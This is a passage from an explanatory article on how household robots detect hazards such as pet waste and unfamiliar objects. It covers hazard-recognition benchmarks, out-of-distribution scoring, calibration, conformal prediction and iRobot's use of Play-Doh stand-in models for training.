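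The objects' small size may also explain the low score. A typical outline is 87 pixels across in an image 4,032 pixels wide. Shrinking the image to 640 pixels wide, the width of iRobot's research pictures, would reduce the outline to about 14 pixels. But Grounding DINO and its fine-tuned version both processed shrunken images, so size alone can't explain the low score without fine-tuning.

It's hard to say how the results would carry over to a living room. Waste may be easier to recognise indoors, because leaves and mud camouflage it outdoors and most floors have fewer things that look like it. But a robot vacuum's camera is much lower than a phone in a person's hand, which may make recognition harder.

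Pretraining on ImageNet more than doubled Mask R-CNN's score, although dog waste isn't one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The network could presumably reuse what it had learned about edges, textures and shapes. YOLO-v9 gained much less. In this test, pretraining helped the networks learn from examples of dog waste, but they still needed those examples.

### Finding hazards without a prompt

A robot's maker can name dog waste as a hazard in advance. *HomeSafeBench* (Yao, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chat models could find hazards that nobody had named for them. The models inspected rooms in a simulated home. At each step, a model saw a 640-by-360-pixel first-person image and chose a command, such as walking, turning, looking down or reporting a hazard. It had at most 20 steps.

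The benchmark has 1,000 such tasks with 3,000 hazards, between one and five per task. The hazards include a pillow on a stove, a microwave in a sink, a knife on a coffee table and a bowl in a walkway. To score, the model had to report both the kind of danger and the object. The study first appeared in September 2025, and a later revision tested newer models, including GPT-5.5.

| Inspector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
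|---|---|---|---|
| Human (50 tasks) | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 41.4% | 29.9% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30.4% | 31.2% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 47.2% | 11.6% | 18.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after CueBack training | 58.3% | 37.1% | 45.3% |

The human figure comes from one person, but it shows that the simulator's pictures are clear enough for a person to spot the hazards. Seed-2.0-Pro, the best of the untrained models, missed 70% of them. Yao and colleagues report that models generally miss hazards more often than they report ones that aren't there, though GPT-5.5 made both errors about equally often.

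To build the test, the researchers generated 3,042 candidate hazards by rule and asked GPT-5.5 to check each one, giving it ten views of the spot and a note that named the objects and the supposed danger. They kept only the 580 candidates that it confirmed. GPT-5.5 had therefore accepted every hazard in the test when it had good views and a hint, but it found 31% of them when it had to explore without a hint.

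Some of that loss came from poor exploration. GPT-5.5 spent 58% of its actions turning on the spot, and its F1 score fell by only 2.4 points when the researchers stopped it from walking. A robot vacuum wouldn't have this problem, since it covers the whole floor. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the loss to weak recognition of risks, and the results by type of hazard partly support this. GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% on things to trip over, but 13.8% on objects that might fall and 11.5% on dangers to children. A knife on a coffee table is easy to see, so the model may well have seen it without treating it as dangerous.

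The objects in *HomeSafeBench*, such as a pillow and a stove, are common, and only their combinations are unusual. The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how well models recognise hearing aids or pet waste, and better evidence about a robot's ability to judge a situation. Gairola and colleagues' experiments with unusual neighbouring objects suggest that odd combinations also make the individual objects harder to recognise.

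Training helped here too. Yao and colleagues first mapped routes through eight rooms in two other simulated homes, with the correct report at each hazard. A model that only copies such a route would learn to walk straight to hazards it can't yet see. Their method, CueBack, traces the route back to the first picture that shows the hazard and attaches a written reason to every step. The reason for steps before that picture is to explore an unchecked part of the room, and for later steps it is to approach something suspicious.

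After training on 3,158 of these routes, Qwen3-VL-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, improved from 18.7% to 45.3% and overtook all the commercial models in the test. Most of the gain didn't depend on the written reasons, since training on the actions alone brought the model to 37.8%. Training with reasons written without the CueBack method brought it to 39.3%. The test home and its hazardous objects were new to the model, but they came from the same simulator and the same five types of hazard, so the gain would probably be smaller in a real home. Even after training, the model missed 63% of the hazards.

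Another benchmark with almost the same name, *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), instead tests whether a model shown video of a robot can warn that the robot is about to do something dangerous, such as putting metal in a microwave. It uses 438 short videos, some from a simulator and some from a video generator. A warning gets full marks if it comes after the danger becomes apparent and at least 0.2 seconds before the point of no return, and later warnings score lower.

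The best model, InternVL3.5-8B, scored 28.4 out of 100, ahead of GPT-5.1 with 21.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 with 18.4. InternVL gave some warning in 97% of the videos, but every video contains a hazard, so a model that always raised the alarm would reach 100%. InternVL warned too early, before there was anything to warn about, in 54% of the videos, and its warning fell within the ideal period in only 22%. GPT-5.1 warned too early in 38% and gave no warning in 25%. Pu and colleagues attribute many of the failures to overlooked objects and poor reasoning about physical consequences.

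GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 date from 2025, so their scores are weak evidence of what the strongest models can do now. The *HomeSafeBench* results are more recent, but they will also be out of date soon.

### Robots with arms in unfamiliar homes

In a robot with arms, the robot policy is the model that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. It has to determine how to grasp an object as well as identify it. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) describe a policy that the company Physical Intelligence built on a vision-language model. Given the instruction "clean the bedroom", it first generates a smaller task, such as "pick up the pillow", and then produces the movements for it.

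The robots have two arms, wheels and four cameras. Their training included about 400 hours of recordings of the same kinds of robot working in about 100 homes. But 97.6% of the examples in the first phase of training came from other sources, including simpler robots, laboratory tasks and web images with captions, questions or labelled boxes.

To find out how much the number of homes matters, Black and colleagues trained versions of the model with recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. They kept the number of examples the same, so any improvement had to come from the variety of locations. They then had each version put dishes in a sink, an item in a drawer and laundry in a basket, and make a bed, in mock kitchens and bedrooms new to all of them.

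Performance generally rose with the number of training locations. With 104 locations, the policy did about as well as one trained in the test rooms themselves, which suggests that about 100 varied homes can be enough for a robot to do simple chores in a new one. This result also depended on the other training data. Policies trained only on the mobile robots' recordings did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test rooms.

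The full policy also worked in three real homes, where it scored about as well as in the mock rooms. The scores give partial credit, such as one point for picking up a plate and another for placing it in the sink, so they can't be compared with the 56% of whole tasks that Figure's humanoids completed in 30 homes. Black and colleagues report that the robot still struggled with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills that its own arm hid from the camera.

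A separate experiment tested five kinds of object that were absent from the training set: a funnel, a pill bottle, a grill lighter, an ordinary lighter and safety goggles. All five were on a kitchen counter, and the robot had to put the one named in the instruction into a drawer. The researchers placed the named object farther away than the others, so a policy that ignored the instruction would pick it at most about 20% of the time. Success on these objects also rose with the number of training locations, but more slowly than success on familiar kinds.

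Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025), the company's own summary, gives the figures for the final policy and for versions without some of the training data.

| Training data | Right object chosen | Right object put away |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 94% | 94% |
| No web images | 80% | 74% |
| No laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| No data from fixed arms in other homes | 33% | 31% |

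The web images clearly helped the robot connect a word like "funnel" with the right object, but robot recordings from many homes mattered even more. When the policy was trained with the web images but without those recordings, it chose the right object only a little more often than chance. Web knowledge seems to be of little use to a robot that hasn't learned to act on it in varied surroundings.

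The policy put familiar kinds of object away in only 83% of trials, more likely because the two tests differed than because unfamiliar objects are easier. The familiar objects had to go into a drawer in one scenario and a sink in another, while the unfamiliar ones only had to go into a drawer.

The objects were also unfamiliar only in a narrow sense. The policy's vision-language model had been trained on web data before its robot training began, and that data very probably included funnels and goggles. Even the version without web images started from that model. The robot was also given the object's name and had only five objects to choose from. It never had to recognise that an object was strange, or leave alone something it shouldn't touch. A household robot needs both abilities to avoid mistakes such as putting pet waste in the laundry.

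Physical Intelligence has since published successors. It describes π*0.6, from November 2025, as a way to raise success rates and speed through reinforcement learning, in which a policy improves by practising. A December 2025 post explores how its models learn from videos of people. Such videos could add variety with less effort than taking a robot to another home.

### Would such a model fit on a cheap robot?

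Memory is the first obstacle. Developers often store each parameter in two bytes, so a model with a billion parameters needs about 2 gigabytes just to store them. The following figures are calculated from the models' sizes.

| Model | Parameters | Memory at two bytes each |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, as in iRobot's experiment | 0.012 billion | 0.02 GB |
| Grounding DINO (tiny) | 0.17 billion | 0.3 GB |
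| π0.5 | about 3.3 billion | 6.6 GB |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | about 4 billion | 8 GB |

Storing each parameter in half a byte would cut these figures to a quarter, usually with some loss of accuracy. A small open-vocabulary detector could then fit on modest hardware. A 4-billion-parameter model would still need 2 gigabytes of memory and a processor fast enough to run it, which is easier to justify in a $20,000 humanoid than in a robot vacuum. Commercial chat models like GPT-5.5 run in data centres, so a robot could only reach them over the internet.

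Response time is the other obstacle. In HD-Guard, a monitoring system built by Pu and colleagues, a 9-billion-parameter model processes video continuously and passes doubtful scenes to a 30-billion-parameter model. The system took 3.1 seconds on average to respond. A vacuum moving at an assumed 0.3 metres per second would travel 93 centimetres in that time, so it would have to send its picture while the hazard was still about a metre away, when a small pile would fill few of the image's pixels.

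A vacuum can stop and wait, so a three-second delay hardly matters if it requests help a few times per run, though it would be intolerable at every sock. Delays are a bigger problem for robot arms, which may be holding a glass when the next command is due. π0.5 plans one second of movement at a time, as 50 separate commands, so the model needn't run 50 times a second, but it must have the next plan ready when the last one ends. In June 2025 Physical Intelligence presented a method intended to keep large policies fast and precise despite such delays.

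A large model can also be useful without running on the robot. Crall used detectors trained on the earlier photographs to suggest outlines for the later ones, then checked every suggestion by hand. A maker could do the same with a large model and pictures from test homes, then train a small detector on the corrected labels. This would speed up the labelling, but someone would still have to find the hazards that the large model missed.

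If a robot is to use a larger model during a run, its small model has to detect when the larger one is needed. HD-Guard's small model sorts scenes into green, yellow and red, and only the yellow ones go to the large model. If the small model confidently misclassifies a hearing aid as part of the carpet and marks the scene green, the large model never receives that scene.

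## Can a robot tell that it does not recognise something?

A classifier assigns one of its labels even to an object that fits none of them. But software can use the same network to calculate a score that estimates how unfamiliar the input is, which researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. If the score passes a threshold, the robot can steer around the object, photograph it or ask for help.

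### Scoring unfamiliarity

The simplest method flags an object if even its best label gets a low softmax confidence. Suppose a classifier that has labels only for cables, socks and shoes gives the following raw scores to a cable half hidden by a sock and to a hearing aid.

| Object | Cable | Sock | Shoe | Highest confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-hidden cable | 9 | 7 | 2 | 88% | −9.1 |
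| Hearing aid | 4 | 1 | 0 | 94% | −4.1 |

Softmax makes the hearing aid look more familiar than the cable. The cable has high raw scores for two classes, so softmax splits the confidence between them. The hearing aid has low raw scores for all three classes, but its score for "cable" is well above the other two, so "cable" gets most of the confidence.

The energy score takes account of how high the raw scores are overall:

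E = −log(e^(z_1) + e^(z_2) + … + e^(z_n))

Low raw scores give a high energy, so here a threshold of −6 would flag the hearing aid and accept the cable. But ordinary training doesn't ensure that unfamiliar objects get low raw scores. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) points to a common step that rescales a network's internal values using averages from the training data. For unfamiliar inputs those averages are wrong, which can make the raw scores abnormally high. If the hearing aid's scores were 10, 3 and 2, both methods would accept it as a cable.

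Other methods look at the network's features, the list of numbers that describes an object just before the last layer. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an object's features f lie from the average features μ_k of class k:

d_k = √((f − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ_k))

Σ records how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. The software flags an object that is far from even the closest class. Suppose cables average 10 on one feature and 2 on another, unrelated feature, with typical spreads of 4 and 0.5. A hearing aid at (6, 5) is one spread from the cable average on the first feature and six on the second, which gives a distance of about 6.1. An unusually long cable at (16, 2.5) has a distance of only 1.8, although its straight-line distance from the average is greater than the hearing aid's.

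A nearest-neighbour score instead measures the distance to one of the closest training examples, such as the fiftieth closest. It makes no assumption about the shape of each class, but the robot has to store the examples. Storing the 261,695 boxes in the iRobot experiment, with 512 features each at two bytes per feature, would take about 0.27 gigabytes, more than ten times as much as the ResNet-18 network.

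A robot can also estimate how densely the known objects fill each region of this space and flag anything that falls in a sparse region. Feng, Lee and colleagues (2023) did this with a detector's raw scores in *Topology-Matching Normalizing Flows for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Robot Learning*. Their density model starts from a simple distribution and stretches it to fit the data. Starting from a single cluster tends to leave thin bridges of density between classes, and an unknown object that falls on a bridge looks familiar. They therefore let the starting distribution have several clusters. The method needs only one pass through the network, and they ran it on a flying inspection robot with little extra memory or delay.

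Finally, a developer can train several models separately and measure how much they disagree. If p_m is the list of confidences from model m, p̄ is the average of these lists and H(p) = −Σ p_k log p_k measures how evenly a list spreads its confidence, then

disagreement = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m).

If three models each give 90% to a different label and 5% to each of the other two, their disagreement is 0.70. If all three divide their confidence evenly among the labels, as they might for an ambiguous picture, their disagreement is zero because their predictions are identical. Models trained on the same data can also give the same wrong answer, and five models need about five times as much computation as one.

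### What calibration can fix

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 1,000 boxes with a confidence of 80%, about 800 should have the right label. If only 650 do, the model is overconfident by 15 points. The expected calibration error, a common summary, is the average of these gaps across bands of confidence, weighted by the number of boxes in each band. If half the boxes are in bands with a gap of 15 points and half are in bands with a gap of 4, the error is 9.5 points.

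The usual fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by a constant T before applying softmax. A developer chooses T using labelled images that the model hasn't trained on. With T = 2, confidence falls from 88% to 72% for the half-hidden cable and from 94% to 74% for the hearing aid. Confidence is still higher for the hearing aid, so it still looks more familiar than the cable.

Calibration is useful because the threshold for avoiding a hazard depends on accurate probabilities. But developers can check calibration only on labelled objects, so the result doesn't show how confident the model will be about anything else.

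### How well the scores work on classifiers

Researchers usually compare these scores by their AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of unknown objects flagged against the share of known objects flagged by mistake. It equals the chance that a random unknown object scores as less familiar than a random known one, so random guessing gives 50%. Tests often separate near unknowns from far ones. The survey *Towards Open World Detection* (2025) defines near unknowns as unseen classes similar in meaning to the known classes, and far unknowns as images with very different content or style.

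*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) compared about 40 methods. The table gives the AUROC for some of those applied to a ResNet-50 classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

| Score | Near unknowns | Far unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax confidence | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| The same after temperature scaling | 77.1% | 87.6% |
| Energy | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 55.4% | 74.3% |
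| Nearest neighbours | 71.1% | 90.2% |
| ASH | 78.2% | 95.7% |

ASH, which discards many of the network's internal values before calculating a score, did best here but did worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10, a smaller collection. Zhang and colleagues found no method that did best in every test. Temperature scaling helped only slightly.

All these methods did 9 to 19 points worse on near unknowns, partly because the researchers sorted the ImageNet test collections into near and far by how difficult each had proved. For CIFAR-10, they sorted the collections by content, and the gap for softmax was under 3 points. For the similar CIFAR-100, softmax did slightly better on near unknowns. An unknown object is usually harder to flag when it resembles known ones, but how much harder depends heavily on the test.

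Known objects in unfamiliar conditions caused a bigger problem, one that a robot vacuum would often run into. Most methods lost over 10 points on near unknowns when the test included blurred, noisy and stylised pictures of known classes. Softmax fell from 76.0% to 60.8% because it tended to mistake a strange picture of a known object for an unknown object.

Better training can help. Training the classifier on randomly altered pictures raised ASH's result on near unknowns to 82.2%. A classifier built on DINOv2, a large network trained on unlabelled images, also beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design in every comparison. But some scores are far slower to calculate than softmax, which is a bigger problem on a robot vacuum than in a data centre.

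### Detectors overlook most unknown objects

A classifier receives an image that already contains an object, but a detector has to find the object first. Until recently, the standard test didn't measure whether detectors found the object.

Wilson and colleagues used that test on a Faster R-CNN detector trained on the 20 object classes in the Pascal VOC dataset. On pictures of other objects from OpenImages, softmax reached an AUROC of 81.9%, energy 83.0%, nearest neighbours 85.1%, and their own method, SAFE, 92.3%. SAFE takes features from four of the detector's layers and trains a small extra network to distinguish ordinary pictures of known objects from copies with tiny, deliberately disruptive changes, so it needs no examples of unknown objects. But on pictures from COCO, the same version of SAFE scored 80.3%, below the 86.1% of nearest neighbours.

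*FindMeIfYouCan* (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, 2025) showed that such numbers can be misleading. The test scores only the boxes that the detector draws, so an unknown object without a box doesn't count as an error. In one set of pictures meant to contain only unknown objects, a detector trained on street scenes drew no boxes in 59% of the images. Some pictures also contained known objects, such as people and dining tables, so the test could treat a correct label as a mistake.

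The researchers removed these overlaps by hand and built a new test of 7,767 images. For a detector trained to recognise dogs, cats and televisions, near unknowns include foxes, leopards and laptops. The researchers set each method's threshold to accept 95% of known objects, then counted what happened to every labelled unknown object. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN with the energy score on COCO images. The last column is calculated from the other two and includes badly placed boxes.

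| Unknown objects | Flagged as unknown | Given a known label | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 24.8% | 16.0% | 59.2% |
| Far | 9.9% | 9.8% | 80.3% |
| Farther | 3.0% | 2.0% | 95.0% |

With softmax scores instead of energy scores, the method flagged only 10.2% of near unknowns and gave 33.5% a known label. A better score mainly moves objects from the second column to the first. It doesn't help with objects in the third column, because they have no box to score.

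Near unknowns are thus easier both to find and to mislabel. A fox looks enough like a dog for the detector to draw a box around it and label it a dog. Averaged over the detectors, the methods flagged about 14% of near unknowns as unknown, and between 3% and 9% of the farthest ones. The ViM method had an AUROC of 91.4% on the farthest COCO objects but flagged only 3.9% of them.

The "farther" results come from detectors trained on street scenes instead of Pascal VOC, so distance from the training data isn't the only difference. A lower detection threshold would produce more boxes, probably including more unknown objects but also more false detections, such as patches of carpet. Vision-language models, which Montoya and colleagues left for future work, might do better. But the results suggest that ordinary detectors that fit on a cheap robot would usually give no warning of a truly strange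 object.

### Fifty false alarms for one hazard

Even a very good unknown-object detector would have trouble in a home, because most things on the floor are harmless. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 harmless objects and one unknown hazard in a month. The detector flags 95% of unknown hazards and, by mistake, 5% of harmless objects. These are invented rates, and the first is far better than anything in Montoya and colleagues' test. The robot should then expect 0.95 correct alarms and 50 false ones:

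P(hazard | alarm) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 50) ≈ 1.9%

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, about one alarm in 54 is real. For half of them to be real, the rate would have to fall to about 0.1%. If the rate stayed at 5% but the detector found only 14% of unknown hazards, the average for near unknowns in Montoya and colleagues' test, about one alarm in 358 would be real.

Repeated views can make false alarms more common. If a robot sees each object in ten frames, and each frame has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, then about 40% of harmless objects will trigger at least one. If the robot waited until three of the ten frames raised an alarm, the rate would fall to about 1.2%. In practice, the frames aren't independent. A rug with an odd pattern will look odd in most of them, so it may still trigger an alarm on every run.

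Whether 50 false alarms are acceptable depends on how the robot responds to them. If it skips a patch 20 centimetres square each time, it leaves 2 square metres uncleaned over the month, which few owners would notice. Owners would probably notice if it always skipped the same rug. If it stopped and waited for help each time, it would interrupt its cleaning more than once a day, and nearly all of those stops would be unnecessary.

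Part of the problem is that unfamiliar things are often irrelevant to the task. *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (McAllister, Kahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot trained in buildings with white ceilings. A black ceiling is unfamiliar but does not affect whether the robot will crash.

They tested several rules on images from a small radio-controlled car, using one building for training and another for testing. A model predicted the time until a collision, and the car would request help if

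μ − βσ < 2 seconds,

where μ is the average prediction, σ is the uncertainty and β sets the caution. With a prediction of 5 seconds and an uncertainty of 1.5, the car would continue at β = 1 and request help at β = 3. The table shows the share of crashes averted when the car drove without help for 50%, 70% or 90% of the time.

| Rule for requesting help | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliarity of the picture | 23.6% | 13.3% | 7.6% |
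| One collision model | 85.3% | 73.9% | 50.7% |
| Several models | 89.6% | 81.7% | 65.2% |
| Several models and redrawn pictures | 91.4% | 83.0% | 64.0% |

Stopping at random half the time would prevent about half the crashes, so relying on unfamiliarity alone was worse than chance. The last rule uses a generative model to redraw each picture as several versions of a scene from the training building, then makes a collision prediction for each version. If only the ceiling is unfamiliar, the predictions are all the same and the car drives on. The model may redraw an unknown obstacle as different things in different versions, so the predictions vary and the car requests help.

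The experiment used tiny images and networks from 2018, and it assumed that help always prevents a crash, so the exact percentages are of little use today. The trade-off between autonomy and safety remains, though. With several models and 90% autonomy, the car would still have had about a third of the crashes.

### Steering round anything tall enough

A robot can avoid some of these difficulties by ignoring what an object is. If a depth sensor detects something more than a certain height above the floor, the robot steers around it.

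The height limit is hard to choose. Suppose a door sill is 15 millimetres high, a hearing aid lying on its side is 10 and a cable is 5. A limit of 20 lets the robot cross the sill but also run over the hearing aid and the cable. A limit of 8 protects the hearing aid but keeps the robot out of the next room, unless its map marks the sill as safe to cross. A limit below 5 would protect the cable but would not make sense for a whole home, because rug edges are often higher than that.

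Measurement errors also limit how small a height the robot can reliably detect. If height errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 millimetres, about 16% of points on a flat floor will appear to be at least 5 millimetres high, and about 0.1% at least 15 millimetres. Software can reduce false detections by requiring several neighbouring points to agree, but a thin cable provides few such points.

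Depth sensing picks up many of the bulky objects that detectors miss. It can still miss low objects, such as cables, jewellery, flattened pet waste and puddles, and these are often the ones that matter most.

The rule requires paying for the sensor and leaves some floor uncleaned. A margin of 5 centimetres around a shoe 30 centimetres long and 10 wide leaves 500 square centimetres uncleaned. For twenty such objects, the total is one square metre, mostly around things that a vacuum could have approached more closely or pushed aside. The rule is even less useful for a robot with an arm, which has to touch objects to do its job.

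### Asking the owner

iRobot's Roomba j7+ could already send its owner a picture of an unfamiliar object and ask what to do when it went on sale in September 2021, according to Reviewed's *iRobot debuts a new Roomba that can avoid wires and pet poo*. A person can usually identify a hearing aid at a glance, so the answers should be far better than those of any unfamiliarity score.

But the robot can't ask about an object that its detector has missed, and if the detector is too sensitive, the owner gets too many questions. At the invented rates above, the robot would send about 51 pictures a month, and only one would show a real hazard. Answering them all would take under nine minutes at ten seconds each. The greater risk is that the owner stops looking at the pictures and misses the hazard.

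If the robot asks its owner about an object after the run, the answer also comes too late for the first encounter. The robot could stop and wait for an answer, but that might take all afternoon if its owner is at work. It could also avoid the object and ask later, which leaves only a patch of floor uncleaned.

The pictures also show the inside of someone's home. iRobot's director of privacy told Reviewed that the company would delete the personal information of any customer who asked, anywhere in the world, within 30 days.

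### Learning the objects in one home

A household contains far fewer kinds of object than the world does, and most of them stay there for years. In *Robot In a Room*, Song, Zhang and Xiao (2015) proposed that a robot should learn everything in its own home and treat anything else as new.

Their robot first spends a few hours scanning the rooms with four cameras that also measure depth, while nothing else moves. Software builds a three-dimensional map and picks a small set of pictures that together cover every visible surface. Online workers outline and name the objects in them, and the software uses the map to match outlines of the same object in different pictures. The researchers estimated that the labelling would cost about $100 and take about an hour for a typical apartment.

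Afterwards, the robot uses its position on the map to identify walls, floors and other fixed surfaces. It compares the rest of the picture with its stored models of the home's objects. If an object was partly hidden during the first scan, the software cautiously extends its label over the newly visible part, checking colour, shape and size. If a large area still has no label, the robot sends the picture to the online workers. The researchers suggested a subscription of $10 a month for this service, which would bring the first year's cost to $220.

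Song and colleagues tested the system in a kitchen, an office, a tea area and a meeting area, with between 29 and 329 labelled objects each. It labelled 86.6% of the pixels correctly, and 96.0% of the labels it assigned were right. Help from people raised the share of pixels labelled correctly to 91.0%. Training on the same rooms also helped an older method, which labelled 6.7% of pixels correctly after training on general indoor images and 86.2% after training on these rooms.

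The results are less informative about new objects. Leaving them out of the test hardly changed the scores, which could mean that the system handled them well or that they covered few pixels. The researchers also assumed that objects keep their shape, but cables and socks constantly change theirs. The cameras were mounted on a shelf 1.4 metres high, and the software took about ten minutes per picture. Modern computers and methods should be much faster, but a robot vacuum's low viewpoint and objects that change shape would still cause problems.

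This approach should always flag pet waste as new, because pet waste is never a permanent part of the home. But it also flags a parcel, a guest's shoes and a child's birthday presents. The robot can detect that something has changed since the scan, but it still needs a label or a person to determine whether the change is dangerous.

### Asking for help at a chosen error rate

Instead of picking a confidence threshold by feel, a developer can use conformal prediction, a statistical method that gives the robot a set of possible labels. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate α, such as 5%, and collects n labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on. For each, software calculates

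s = 1 − confidence in the correct label.

It sorts these values and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as its limit q. For a new object, the set contains every label whose confidence is at least 1 − q. With 99 examples and α = 5%, q is the 95th smallest value. If that value is 0.8, the set contains every label with a confidence of at least 20%.

Suppose a robot's model gives 55% to cable, 40% to sock and 5% to shoe. The set then contains cable and sock. A vacuum can steer around the object without asking for help, because it should avoid both. A robot that uses its arm to put socks in the laundry but leaves cables alone should ask for help.

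If the new objects come from the same mix of homes and conditions as the examples, the correct label will be in the set at least 95% of the time on average, even if the model is badly calibrated. The method doesn't limit the number of questions, though. A poor model produces larger sets, so the owner has to answer more often.

The guarantee doesn't cover unknown classes, since a set can't contain a label that the model lacks. In the first example, the model gave the hearing aid 94% confidence for "cable", so the set would contain only that label and the robot wouldn't ask. A developer can apply the same method to an unfamiliarity score, using known objects as the examples. That limits false alarms to 5% of known objects, but it doesn't guarantee how many unknown ones the robot will detect. The guarantee can also fail for known objects in a new home whose floors, lighting or belongings differ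 from those in the examples.

Rare classes are a problem even when the conditions match. The 95% is an average over all objects, so the sets could include the right label for nearly every shoe and still leave it out for most piles of pet waste. The developer can calculate a separate limit for each class, but that takes at least 19 examples of pet waste for an error rate of 5%, and at least 199 for 0.5%. With fewer examples, the method has to include "pet waste" in the set for every object, so the robot would have to avoid or ask about everything it sees.

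## How did hand-made examples teach robots to avoid pet waste?

Pet waste is a rare class, so a maker that needs thousands of varied photographs of it can't wait for pets to have accidents. iRobot made imitation pet waste when it developed the Roomba j7+, a robot vacuum that it announced in September 2021. These imitations are stand-in objects, physical copies of a hazard that developers use for training or testing.

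### Why iRobot chose a camera

In November 2014, one of Chantelle Darby's dogs had an accident at about the time her Roomba began its nightly run. By morning, the robot had smeared waste through most of her home. Darby and her husband threw out a rug, some power cords and the Roomba, according to Metz in *The new Roomba uses AI to avoid smearing dog poop all over*. They bought another Roomba and ran it during the day, but eventually it happened again.

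In 2016, a Facebook post by another owner, Jesse Newton, drew wide attention to the problem. A third owner told the *Guardian*, in an account Gizmodo repeated, that it had happened to her between five and ten times in two years. The waste got stuck in the wheel treads and brushes. These stories explain why Colin Angle, iRobot's co-founder and chief executive at the time, told Metz that cords caught Roombas most often but pet waste was "the most spectacularly bad", though they don't show how many owners had the problem.

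Angle said that iRobot had spent more than five years considering ways to detect waste, including odour sensors and capacitive sensors, which can measure things like pressure. A pressure sensor has to touch the waste, and a smell spreads through the room, which makes its source hard to locate. A camera can locate a pile from a distance, and this became realistic once iRobot could fit enough computing power into the robot.

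### Joke-shop waste and Play-Doh

The camera needed software that could recognise waste, but according to Siemens' *AI can prevent puppy shame*, there was no robust public set of images for training it. The earlier collections that Crall lists are small. They include a private set from 2019 with 100 photographs of dog waste and MSHIT, a public set from 2020 with 769 photographs of plastic toy waste.

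iRobot therefore built its own library. Angle told Metz that the company started by buying all the realistic joke-shop waste it could find on the internet. It then made hundreds of models from Play-Doh, a children's modelling clay, painted them brown and photographed them from different angles and in different light. The library also included real waste. Angle thought that every employee with a pet had photographed its waste from several angles.

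The accounts disagree about the number of models. In *Finally! A robot vacuum with AI that can sniff out*, Bullard quotes Angle saying in iRobot's own video that the company built "over 100 physical models" and trained its software on over 100,000 images. SlashGear and Metz both report hundreds of models, and SlashGear gives a total of 1 million training images for all kinds of object. Popular Science's *The newest Roomba is finally smart enough to avoid pet poop* repeats Angle's comment to The Verge that he didn't know how many Play-Doh models there were, but that it was "many, many thousands". The first two counts are compatible, since several hundred is also over 100. The third was probably an exaggeration.

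The difference in the number of hand-made models matters because the software learns more from a new shape than from another picture of the same one. If 100,000 images showed 100 models, each model would appear in about 1,000 images, compared with about 20 if there were 5,000 models. None of these accounts gives the share of images that showed real waste, which would be even more useful to know.

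### A guarantee for solid waste

iRobot promised to replace any j7+ that didn't avoid solid pet waste. According to iPhone in Canada's *iRobot Launches AI-Powered Roomba j7+ Vacuum That Can Avoid Your Pet’s Poop*, the promise covered the first year after purchase. It didn't cover diarrhoea or puddles, which are flatter than solid waste and at least as easy to spread.

SlashGear reports that at launch the robot could recognise and avoid only pet waste, cables and docks, with shoes and socks to follow in a software update later that year. The training images already included shoes and socks, so iRobot evidently wanted more than pictures before it used a label in the robot.

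The guarantee might seem to prove that the robot almost never hit waste, but iRobot could have afforded it with a much less reliable robot. Suppose that one household in ten has four accidents a year in the robot's path and the others have none. If the robot avoids 90% of piles, and each encounter is independent, the chance of at least one failure in an affected household is

1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%.

About 3.4% of buyers could then claim a new robot. Even if each replacement cost iRobot the full retail price of $849, the guarantee would add only about $29 to the cost of each robot sold. If the robots avoided pet waste 98% of the time, it would add about $7. These household figures are invented, but they show that a replacement offer is weak evidence of how often a robot fails when it encounters pet waste.

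### What a stand-in adds

With a stand-in, a developer can choose the shape of the object, the floor, the light and the camera angle. Photographing 100 models on 10 floors, in 5 kinds of light and from 20 positions would give 100,000 photographs. Crall's smaller collection of real waste took more than four years of dog walks. A developer can also take the pictures with the robot's own camera at its normal height. Labelling is quick because the developer already knows what each picture shows.

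This control also helps prevent shortcuts, such as treating pale tiles as evidence of waste. A developer can photograph a clay model on pale tiles and on a dark rug, then photograph both floors without it, so that the floor no longer helps the software guess the label. Adding lookalikes such as dark socks would make the training usefully harder, as the leaves and pine cones in Crall's collection do outdoors.

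Stand-ins can also make waste far more common in the training data than in a home, so the scores need correcting. The simplest way is to work with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds at home = odds in training × (prior odds at home / prior odds in training)

Suppose waste makes up 10% of the training images, as it would if Bullard's 100,000 images all showed waste and were part of SlashGear's total of 1 million. The prior odds of waste in training are then 1 to 9. If 1 box in 1,000 shows waste in a home, the prior odds there are 1 to 999, and the correction factor is 9/999, or about 0.009. A calibrated score of 95% in training means odds of 19 to 1. Multiplying them by the correction factor gives odds at home of about 0.17 to 1, a probability of about 15%.

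The robot should still avoid that spot, because 15% is far above the 0.5% threshold in the earlier example. A training score of about 36% becomes 0.5% after the same correction, so if a developer left the score threshold at 50%, the robot would miss some piles worth avoiding.

### What a stand-in may get wrong

The correction assumes that waste in a home looks like waste in the training images. Play-Doh may not look enough like real waste. Fresh waste is moist and can reflect the robot's lamp as a bright spot, while a painted model may be too dull or too even in colour. Waste in a home may also contain grass or hair, and its surface changes as it dries.

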